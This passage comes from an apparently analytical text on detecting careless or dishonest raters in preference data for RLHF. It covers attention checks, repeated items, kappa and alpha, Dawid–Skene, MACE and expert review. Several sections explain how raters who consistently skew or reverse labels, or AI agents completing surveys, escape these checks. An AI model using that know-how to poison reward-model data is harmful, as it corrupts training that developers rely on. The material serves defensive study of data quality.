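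On the platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five good tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted answers. One AI agent, whose designer knew all the tests, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. An agent like this would lose money on cheap surveys, but it might be profitable for expert rating work, which pays much more.

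Other estimates of AI use vary. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but 16% of 400 from a thirteenth company. Prolific funded that study and supplied the detection tool. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This only suggests AI use, since people copy and paste for other reasons too. None of these studies measured AI use by raters on preference comparisons, where a click gives less evidence of AI use than a written paragraph.

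A passed attention check is now poor evidence that a person judged the item. If careful people pass 99% of checks and AI agents pass 99.8%, a pass hardly changes the odds that the rater is a person rather than an agent. A failure points towards a person, since people fail more often. The checks are still a useful and inexpensive way to catch people who click at random by hand. They do nothing about raters who skew labels on purpose, because those raters have to read the responses to skew them.

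### Asking the same question twice

Some people pass an attention check and still contradict themselves. In one of the surveys in *The illusion of moral decline*, 15 of 200 participants failed an attention check, and another 37 gave an answer inconsistent with their own ratings. Repeated items can expose this kind of contradiction in preference data.

Liu and colleagues work out how often a rater's two labels should match by extending the effort-rate model. If the rater flips a coin on an item, the labels match half the time. If the rater judges it carefully, they match with probability 1 − δ/2. Here δ (delta) measures honest wavering: with probability δ a careful rater in effect picks at random the second time, and half of those picks match by luck. A rater with effort rate η therefore matches with probability

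η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater matches on 95% of repeats and a rater who skips a fifth of the items on 86%. To tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, a company needs roughly 100 repeats. For a rater who labels 1,000 items a week, that adds a tenth to one week's work. The number rises steeply if careful raters waver more:

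| Honest wavering (δ) | Matches at full effort | Matches at η = 0.8 | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | about 30 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 86% | roughly 100 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 78% | about 330 |
| 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |

δ may not be as small as Liu and colleagues expect. The last row uses the 68% match rate from the small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If all the participants were careful both times, δ was 0.64, and at that level repeats would be almost useless for measuring effort. But δ is presumably much lower for pairs with a clear winner.

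Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and ideally in a different session, so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough for a reliable estimate. By the formula above, that is enough to catch raters who answer at random but too few to catch those who skip part of the work. A company that flagged anyone with three or more mismatches in 20 repeats would flag 7.5% of fully careful raters (at δ = 0.1) and miss nearly half of those who skip a fifth of the work.

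The company should also reverse the order of the two responses the second time, so that a rater who always clicks the first option never chooses the same response twice. Otherwise this rater's answers would match every time.

### Why unusual opinions do no harm here

The formula doesn't contain p, the share of people who prefer the first response. So a rater who always prefers short answers, in a population that mostly likes long ones, still gives the same answer on 95% of repeats. The same rater had only a 51% chance of passing the gold test in which four of the 20 items rewarded detail.

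Repeats are also more informative than comparisons with someone else's labels when opinion is divided. If 70% of people prefer the first response in each pair, two careful people drawn from that population agree 58% of the time, or 56% if one of them skips a fifth of the items. Distinguishing these two rates takes about 10,000 comparisons, far more than the roughly 100 repeats that suffice when δ is 0.1. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that repeats are better unless careful raters often change their answers or almost everyone prefers the same response.

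But a match shows only that the rater did the same thing twice. Someone who reverses every label about one political party will reverse them again on the repeats, and so will match as often as an honest rater. In the notation of the deterrence condition, q equals f, so the threat of removal for failing repeats gives this rater no reason to stop. A rater who picks the longer response without reading either one matches perfectly, and so does one who relies on a chatbot that gives the same verdict each time. A very high match rate might be a warning sign, since with δ = 0.1 a careful rater would match on all of 100 repeats less than 1% of the time, but it could also mean that the rater has firm opinions.

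Repeated items also fail to detect consistent misunderstandings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the company meant something else.

Stiennon and colleagues had already used a related check on a whole workforce in 2020. Their raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers worried that the raters' standards might drift during the project. They therefore included in most batches some comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and summaries written by people. A change in how often raters chose the model's summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed about the same.

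This check reveals little about individual raters. If raters choose the model's summary 40% of the time and one rater in 50 starts reversing every label, the share rises to 40.4%. A skew present from the first batch doesn't show up as drift.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

A company that finds inconsistent raters still has to decide whether to drop their labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues examined inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and reported that filtering it out can change the results considerably.

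Some raters in PRISM scored the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In their main analysis, they found this in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, or 20%. In a robustness check with the same settings, they found it in 55% of about 44,000 pairs, so the true rate is uncertain.

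*PluriHarms* has no repeated prompts, so its filtering analysis uses a different measure. It sorts the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, it divides the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of an equal number of that rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio means that the rater scores prompts on that theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means that those scores vary about as much as the randomly picked ones.

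The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified each prompt as harmful if most raters scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped this classification for 18.6% of prompts.

Both effects are probably smaller than the numbers suggest. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The paper's appendix reports flips in simulated panels of five raters. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the reported figure may combine them. Some prompts would also flip if a company removed half the raters at random, because Li and colleagues aimed nearly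 two thirds of their prompts at the middle of the harm scale.

The measure is also questionable. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts with every degree of harm on each subject, from the legal steps for buying guns to a guide to smuggling them. A rater who scores those two prompts 5 and 95 is judging well but has a large spread within the theme, while one who scores everything about guns at 90 seems consistent. This might also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, because people who treat a whole subject as dangerous will have both high scores and little spread.

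### Careless or unsure

Removing inconsistent raters is sensible if they are careless, but if they are unsure, it discards some information about which questions people find hard.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention is not the main explanation, partly because the raters had passed attention checks. This is weak evidence, because someone who reads 80% of the prompts has a good chance of passing three checks. Better evidence comes from three pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. On two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% on a pair about finding security flaws in software and 24% on a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Random scoring should make large gaps about equally common in all three pairs, but they were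 concentrated where the question was technical and hard to judge.

Some of the gaps may not be errors. On the reactor pair, raters scored one wording 15 points higher on average, apparently because many of them thought "ignoring alarms" made the request worse.

Ghafouri and colleagues read 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and 25 to the rater having no real opinion, often about greetings and thanks. These two causes are hard to tell apart, as with the greeting scored at 10, 50 and 100, so the count of four could easily be too low.

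The inconsistency also seems to come more from the questions than from the raters. Age, politics, education and personality predicted almost none of it in *PluriHarms*, and the raters didn't divide into a good group and a bad one. In the researchers' statistical model, about half of the remaining variation was between harm themes and only 11% was between raters. Removing raters is therefore a poor remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without a penalty, which would at least give honest raters an alternative to making up a number.

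## Agreement thresholds and reliability scores

A project that collects several labels per item can compare raters with one another without known answers. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement among people who code texts, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Repeated items measure stability, which means that one person gives the same answers again. Agreement between raters measures replicability, which means that different people working independently give the same answers. Gold items measure accuracy, which means that the answers match a trusted standard. Krippendorff considers replicability stronger evidence than stability but weaker than accuracy.

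Companies can set agreement thresholds for labels and comparisons. They can also use agreement to calculate a reliability score for each rater, then use that score to weight the rater's labels or to remove the rater.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), explain why this figure is a poor basis for comparing projects. Two people who click at random agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. They also agree more often if both favour the same option. With two options, if each rater chooses the same favoured label 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

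Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the sum, over all labels, of one rater's rate of using the label times the other's. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe and agree on 80 of them. If each says "safe" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11. If each says "safe" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6.

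| | Each says "safe" 90% of the time | Each says "safe" half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "safe" | 80 | 40 |
| Both say "unsafe" | 0 | 40 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | −0.11 | 0.6 |

Kappa is negative in the first case, even though the raters agree on 80% of items, because each rater flagged ten responses as unsafe and they had none of those in common. A company that wants to find unsafe responses has learned almost nothing from them. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave.

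Kappa is simpler to calculate for preference comparisons. If the company shuffles the order of the responses, each rater should pick the first one about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 2Aₒ − 1.

When raters score on a scale, a small difference between two labels should count for less than a large one, and weighted kappa allows for this. Nvidia's version for its HelpSteer datasets squares the gap between the two scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

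Krippendorff's alpha is defined in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people judge ten items and agree on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1, so the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, Dₑ, is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095, which is barely better than chance despite 60% raw agreement.

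Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a workforce of thousands who each see only a small part of the data. But its value depends on how the analyst measures the distance between labels. For one small dataset from four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.74 when he treats the labels as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers.

### Where the 0.67 and 0.8 cut-offs come from

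Many researchers regard a kappa or alpha of 0.8 as good and anything from 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. These thresholds come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, a method in which researchers code texts such as newspaper articles by hand and then look for correlations between the coded variables. According to Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), the argument for 0.8 was that these correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower.

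Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) recommended kappa to language researchers and passed on the two cut-offs, along with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. Language researchers adopted the cut-offs more readily than the caveat. Other fields settled on different cut-offs. Artstein and Poesio report, for example, that many medical researchers accept values above 0.4. Krippendorff later described 0.8 as "a pretty low standard".

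Reidsma and Carletta tested whether the 0.8 threshold is meaningful for machine learning. They simulated 3,000 examples with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human error, trained a neural network on 2,000 of them and tested it on the rest. When the errors were random, the network learned the real pattern even from data with a very low kappa. It was more accurate than it appeared, because some of its correct answers didn't match the corrupted test labels and were counted as wrong.

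The other kind of simulated error was overuse of one of the five labels. The network learned this bias along with the real pattern, and then scored too high on the test because the test labels had the same bias. When the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

An agreement threshold is most sensitive to random clicking, which is less harmful than consistent bias because a model can partly average it out given enough data. The threshold can miss a consistent bias, which a model learns, because raters who share the bias will agree with one another.

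A single agreement figure for a whole dataset can also hide a bad rater. Artstein warns in a chapter on agreement that global coefficients may hide differences between raters and between items. Suppose 50 raters agree with one another 72% of the time on preference comparisons, and one of them starts reversing every label. That rater then agrees with the others 28% of the time, but average agreement across all pairs of raters falls by less than two percentage points. Calculating agreement separately for each rater would expose the problem.

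### What preference raters achieve

Two early OpenAI projects published detailed agreement figures. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters at Scale AI to choose the best of four pieces of text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people compare two summaries at a time. The last column of the table below converts the figures to approximate kappas, assuming that people chose each position equally often.

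| Project | Who agreed | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | about 60% | 0.47 |
| | Researchers with raters, on positive sentiment | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researchers with raters, on summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with raters | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Raters with one another | 72% | 0.44 |

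None of these comes near 0.67. Ziegler and colleagues explain that their task had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts were similar, so even people who understood it the same way often disagreed. They say this complicated quality control. If the researchers themselves agree only 60% of the time, they can't easily tell how much of their disagreement with raters is the raters' fault.

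Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Their raters apparently agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another. But the difference is only four percentage points, about the size of its standard error, and the project had kept only raters who agreed with the researchers often enough.

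Agreement also depended on how hard the comparisons were. It ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A company that applied the same threshold to hard and easy comparisons would penalize raters for being assigned hard ones.

Careful raters often disagree, as explained earlier, and this limits how high kappa can go. If a share p of people prefers the more popular response in every pair, two careful raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and substituting this into 2Aₒ − 1 gives

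κ = (2p − 1)²

A kappa of 0.8 requires about 95% of people to prefer the same response in each pair, and a kappa of 0.67 requires 91%. If 70% of people prefer the same response, even perfectly careful raters have a kappa of only 0.16.

Skipped work also lowers kappa. If all raters have effort rate η, the formula becomes κ = η²(2p − 1)². The 0.44 in the last row of the table would fit equally well with careful raters on pairs where 83% of people prefer the same response, or with raters who each skip a fifth of the items on pairs where 91% of people do.

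Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve the data by taking the majority of three raters' labels. On comparisons with enough labels, this increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each label had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons.

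Filtering out workers with poorer agreement did not help the reward model. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful, but including them still helped. This fits Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, since extra data can help more than the noise that comes with it hurts. The test is weak evidence about very bad raters, because the project had been firing its worst performers all along.

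Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for Nvidia's 2025 dataset, with about 0.90 for general, science and coding questions and 0.86 for multilingual ones. Although these scores look far better than OpenAI's, they are not comparable, because weighted kappa gives near misses partial credit and the Nvidia scores were calculated after outlying labels had been deleted.

The contractors may also have had an influence. Scores from Scale AI's raters clustered around −2 and +2, while those from Translated's raters, who did the multilingual work, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. Stronger judgments would tend to raise kappa, because scores far from zero increase the disagreement expected by chance.

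### Keeping the labels that agree

For *HelpSteer2*, the earlier Nvidia dataset, at least three raters scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it. The average was 3.41 raters, so about a fifth of the samples needed the two extra raters. As with the later dataset, the project kept the three closest scores. At the end, it dropped samples whose scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total.

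*HelpSteer2* reports that the contractor and the researchers together excluded about half of all annotations. The weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706, but this increase is hard to interpret because the project was clarifying its guidelines while removing labels and raters. Kappa then rose to 0.791 purely because the last deletion dropped samples with wide disagreement.

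Kappa for coherence was only 0.43, probably for the same reason as in the example with few unsafe responses. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4.

Keeping only the closest three of five labels can produce agreement even when raters answer at random. If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three of them always choose the same one. Deleting the other two labels leaves perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1.

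The effect is weaker on a longer scale but still considerable. The later Nvidia dataset uses a scale of −3 to +3 with no zero, so at least three of any five scores are on the same side of zero, and those three can differ by at most two points. The two-point limit can never remove a comparison with five labels. If five raters enter +1, +2, +3, −3 and −3, the project keeps the first three and records a preference of +2, although the average of all five is zero.

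Dropping whole comparisons also skews the data towards pairs on which most people agree. Suppose half of a company's pairs are clear, with 95% of people preferring the same response, and half are close, with 60% preferring the same response. The company collects three careful labels for each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. It keeps 86% of the clear pairs and 28% of the close ones, so close pairs shrink from half of the dataset to a quarter. In the close pairs that remain, the label favours the more popular response 77% of the time rather than 60%. A reward model trained on this data will overestimate how much people agree.

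Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* describes the two-point limit as a balance between keeping data and reducing noise, and acknowledges that raters can differ because of personal preference. The later project also excluded comparisons with a rounded score of zero from reward-model training, but published them.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A project can weight labels instead of deleting them. The right weights depend on each rater's accuracy, which seems to require the right answers to measure. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating accuracy without knowing the answers. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) suggests that this method may have been the first improvement on majority voting.

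Their model assumes that every item has one true answer. As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes it, each item's true answer is drawn at random, and each rater then gives a label with probabilities that depend on that answer. A rater's probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, which shows, for example, how often the rater says "safe" when the true answer is "unsafe". *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two further assumptions: a rater's behaviour stays constant, and, given the true answer, raters make errors independently of one another.

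The only input is the list of who gave which label to which item. The algorithm then goes through these steps, which *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) also uses in a quicker variant:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the true answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the current guesses to estimate that rater's confusion matrix. Estimate how common each answer is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate.
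4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The implementation in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the labels, changes by less than a millionth. It outputs a set of probabilities for each item's answer and a confusion matrix for each rater. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

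Estimating a full confusion matrix takes a lot of data. With six possible answers, each rater's matrix has 30 independent numbers. The 40,476 comparisons in Nvidia's later dataset had three to five labels each, an average of only about 20 to 30 labels per rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes simpler versions, including a "one-coin" model that gives each rater a single accuracy, *a*.

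In the one-coin model with two equally common answers, each rater's vote has the weight

log(a / (1 − a))

| Share of answers the rater gets right | Weight of the rater's vote |
|---|---|
| 90% | log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 |
| 60% | log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 |
| 50% | log(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| 10% | log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 |

If a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses response 1 and two raters who are right 60% of the time choose response 2, response 1 wins by 2.2 to 0.8. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A rater known to be right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so their vote for response 1 is as strong evidence for response 2 as a 90% rater's vote for response 2.

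Constant inversion is therefore easy to detect and can be useful. Suppose four honest raters are each right 90% of the time, and a fifth judges equally well but reverses every label. The simple majority of the five is right on 95.3% of items. When the algorithm compares the raters with this majority, the fifth matches it only about 15% of the time and gets a negative weight. The weighted vote is then right on 99.1% of items. If the company removed the fifth rater instead, the majority of the other four would be right on 97.2%, with ties settled by a coin flip.

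This works only if most raters are honest. If three of the five reversed their labels, the first majority vote would usually be wrong, and the algorithm would tend to settle on the reversed answers. It would then estimate that the two honest raters were right 10% of the time. No one could detect the mistake from the labels alone, because swapping every true answer and replacing each accuracy a with 1 − a gives the same likelihood.

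It also matters whether a rater's accuracy is constant across topics. If a rater who is right 95% of the time reverses the 2% of labels that concern one topic, their overall accuracy falls only to 93%, and the weight of their vote from 2.9 to 2.6. The algorithm therefore counts the reversed labels at nearly full weight.

### MACE and CrowdTruth

Later methods make different assumptions about bad raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these methods, both widely used, which performed poorly in the paper's tests on real spammers.

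MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) starts from a list of labels and assumes that each item has a true answer. It also assumes that a rater either gives the true answer, with probability θ (theta), called the rater's competence, or ignores the item and follows a habit. The habit is a fixed set of probabilities for that rater, such as "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. MACE estimates the true answers and each rater's competence and habit. A project can then remove raters with low competence.

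MACE resembles the effort-rate model, except that an inattentive rater follows a personal habit instead of flipping a coin. More importantly, a careful label in MACE is always correct, so any departure from the supposed truth must be spam, whereas the effort-rate model allows careful raters to disagree because their preferences vary.

For example, a careful rater with typical tastes will choose the more popular response 70% of the time on pairs where 70% of people prefer it. Suppose MACE treats the popular response as correct and assumes that the rater picks at random when not judging. If θ is the rater's competence, meaning the share of items the rater actually judges, then θ + (1 − θ)/2 = 0.7, which gives θ = 0.4. The rater would appear to have ignored 60% of the items despite having judged all of them.

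MACE also cannot represent a rater who is wrong more often than chance. If a rater reverses every label on evenly balanced pairs, the closest fit is a competence of zero, so MACE gives those labels no weight, whereas Dawid–Skene would use them.

CrowdTruth does not assume that each item has a single true answer. It converts each rater's labels into vectors, or lists of numbers, and calculates a quality score by multiplying two measures: how closely the rater agrees with the group's combined labels, and how closely the rater agrees with other individual raters. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.56. Disagreement on ambiguous items lowers a rater's score less than disagreement on clear ones, and agreement with high-scoring raters counts for more. The method calculates scores for raters and items together because each depends on the other.

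Some projects use a simpler score, the average of a rater's kappas with every other rater. Like the other methods, it uses only labels as input.

| Method | Assumption about bad raters | Output for each rater | Effect of reversing every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | They agree little with others | Mean kappa with other raters | Strongly negative score |
| Dawid–Skene | They make errors at constant rates, independently of one another | Confusion matrix | Negative weight, so the labels help |
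| MACE | They ignore the item and follow a habit | Competence from 0 to 1 | Competence near 0 and almost no weight |
| CrowdTruth | They disagree even on clear items | Product of two agreement measures | Low score and little weight |

The last column assumes that most raters are honest and that the items have clear answers. A rater who always gives the most common answer is harder to catch by checking agreement, especially if that answer is much more common than the rest.

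### Scores when there is no true answer

Suppose a company has ten careful raters, and every comparison is between a detailed answer and a short one. Six raters prefer detailed answers and four prefer short ones, and each follows their own preference in 90% of pairs. On average, 58% of the labels favour the detailed answer.

With enough comparisons, Dawid–Skene would label the detailed answer as the true one and estimate that six raters are right 90% of the time and the other four 10%. It would give those four a weight of −2.2, and so count their honest preferences as votes for the answers they rejected. All ten raters would then appear to support the detailed answer, and the model would assign near certainty to a preference held by 58%.

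The algorithm's arithmetic is correct. Ten raters would produce exactly these labels if the detailed answer were correct and four of them were reversing their labels, so no method that uses only the labels can distinguish the two situations.

A different problem with scores based on simple agreement is that they can rank careful raters below someone who flips a coin. In this group, the six raters in the majority agree with their colleagues 54% of the time on average, and the four in the minority 39%. A coin-flipper agrees with each of them 50% of the time. A company that removed the raters with the lowest agreement would remove the four careful raters in the minority before the coin-flipper.

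CrowdTruth might lessen this by treating the pairs as ambiguous, but raters in the minority would still match the group's combined labels less often. When there is no true answer, a reliability score measures how closely a rater follows the most common pattern of preferences among the other raters. A low score is a reason to review the rater's work, but the company needs other evidence to determine the cause. The written justifications that Nvidia required are one thing a reviewer could check.

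## Reviewers, experts and consensus meetings

A reliability score uses only the labels, but a reviewer who reads the prompt, both responses and the rater's written reason can often tell whether the rater overlooked an instruction or just has different tastes. Reading takes time, so a company has to decide which labels to review, who reviews them and whether the rater may respond to the review.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes an early arrangement at OpenAI in which a second rater often gave detailed feedback on a completed task and the first rater had a chance to respond. The response is valuable because the reviewer may be wrong, and a rater who knows the passage can point to the relevant line. Comparing two summaries took about four minutes, including two and a half to read the passage, so a reviewer who rereads everything roughly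 doubles the time spent on each task.

Experts are usually too scarce to read everything, so a project may show them only disputed items. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, an expert settled the cases where a language model's labels differed from the raters'. The labels that raters applied were nearly always right, but for most labels they missed many of the cases where the label applied, often about half. The model caught some of these, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" These rates come from disputed items, so the raters probably missed a smaller share overall. The expert never saw items on which the raters and the model made the same mistake.

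The other common methods are discussion, in which raters talk until they agree, and automated review, in which a model flags, deletes or changes labels.

### How many labels an expert has to check

An expert can also assess a rater by labelling a random sample of the rater's items and counting how often their labels match. Liu and colleagues calculate what one can infer from this count about η, the share of items the rater judges carefully.

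Let p be the probability that a careful rater picks response 1, as before, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time, whatever the expert thinks. A careful rater agrees with probability ppₑ + (1 − p)(1 − pₑ), which equals (1 + c)/2 if

c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

The number c measures how clear the pair is to both of them. It is 1 if both are certain to pick the same response and 0 if either is evenly split. With c̄ as the average of c over all the items, a rater with effort rate η agrees with the expert with probability

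(1 + c̄η)/2

This has the same form as the match rate for repeated items, with c̄ in place of 1 − δ. The table shows how many items an expert must check to tell a fully careful rater from one who skips a fifth of the work, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. If the expert's tastes are typical, the second column gives the share of people who would have to prefer the same response in each pair.

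| c̄ | Share who prefer the same response | Careful rater agrees | Rater with η = 0.8 agrees | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 95% | 86% | about 107 |
| 0.54 | 87% | 77% | 72% | about 700 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 60% | 58% | about 6,500 |

If the raters in Stiennon and colleagues' project were fully careful, the middle row matches their 77% agreement with researchers. A rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would need more than six weeks to reach the 6,500 in the last row, and the expert would have to check them all.

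An expert who knows what most people like is more useful than one with typical tastes. If the expert in the last row always picked the more popular response, c̄ would rise to 0.45 and about 1,100 items would be enough. If the expert's tastes differ from the public's, the check can favour a rater who flips a coin over a careful one. Suppose 70% of people prefer response 1 in each pair but the expert picks it only 20% of the time. A careful rater then agrees with the expert on 38% of items, while the coin-flipper agrees on 50%.

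These figures are for a test that only counts agreements. Liu and colleagues also calculate a limit for the best possible test, which uses the true value of p for every pair. On three datasets (PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), that test needs 100 to 500 checked items to reduce the combined chance of error to a reasonable level. It needs far fewer on Skywork because most of that dataset's pairs have a clear winner.

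This estimate is optimistic because no company knows the true value of p. The limit is also loose. For the first row of the table, the same kind of formula gives about 28 items, roughly a quarter of the 107 that the agreement test needs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weekly expert checks are infeasible. If an expert must examine a few hundred of the 1,000 labels each rater produces every week, the company could hire experts to do the labelling instead. This conclusion is a little too pessimistic, since a company doesn't have to reach a verdict on each rater every week. It could check 50 labels a week and decide after ten weeks, though by then a careless rater would have supplied 10,000 labels.

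The calculation also leaves out the rater's written reasons, which can reveal much more about a single item than the label does. A justification that describes the wrong response, for example, is strong evidence of carelessness even if the label is right.

### Who checks the expert

Hiring experts to do the labelling creates another problem, which Liu and colleagues call "how to assess the expert". Experts can get tired or careless too, and any experts who check their work also need to be checked.

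One way to stop the regress is to define somebody's judgment as the standard. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined their goal as a model whose summaries were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. But the researchers often disagreed with one another, so a rater's score depended partly on which researcher had checked the work.

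A company can also test reviewers the same way it tests raters. Gold items work better here than for most preference comparisons, because some of the questions put to reviewers have a right answer. For example, a company could mix in clear-cut pairs with reversed labels and count how many the reviewer notices. This would show whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they are fair on contested pairs.

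### What agreement after a discussion means

Discussion seems to produce much more agreement than any other method. In the project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

The 95% did not come from an experiment. Stiennon and colleagues report it in a single clause and don't describe which comparisons the researchers discussed or how often each person changed their mind. The discussed comparisons may have differed from the rest. People who discuss a disagreement are also usually trying to resolve it, so a high figure afterward is not surprising.

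The increase could reflect better judgment or conformity, and the figure would be the same either way. One summary may contain a false statement that only one of the two people noticed, and both can see which summary is worse once that person points it out. Or one person may give way to a colleague who is more senior, more stubborn or more willing to prolong the meeting.

A company could test whether consensus comes from one person giving way or from facts raised in discussion by giving the same comparisons to two separate groups. Suppose 70% of people prefer response 1. Two people judging alone then agree 58% of the time. If they meet and one of them always gives way, they agree 100% of the time afterward. But if chance decides who prevails, two separate meetings about the same comparison will reach the same result only 58% of the time, as often as two people judging alone. If the discussion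 brings out facts about the responses, separate meetings should agree more often.

The final labels also depend on who gives way. In the example, 42% of meetings involve a disagreement. If the minority who prefer response 2 win 80% of these arguments because they care more, response 1 ends up with 57% of the labels instead of 70%. A rater who wants to influence the model can therefore do more in a meeting than alone, by changing other people's labels as well. The company would also find this influence harder to detect, since everyone in the meeting ends up agreeing.

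Discussion is safer when it is meant to improve later labels. Before Stiennon and colleagues wrote instructions for most of their raters, they compared many summaries themselves, hired a few people to do the same and talked through the disagreements. During the main project, most comparisons had only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers could show raters where they had disagreed with others on these questions, and sometimes discussed the disagreements with them in video calls. Raters who then judge new items alone still provide independent labels, although they may have picked up the researchers' tastes along with the instructions.

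### Consensus meetings among Google's raters

Some commercial projects reportedly use discussion to change labels that raters have already submitted. In September 2025, an article by Varsha Bansal in the Guardian described this practice at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor that employs people to rate Google's AI products, including the chatbot Gemini. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reprinted the article in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

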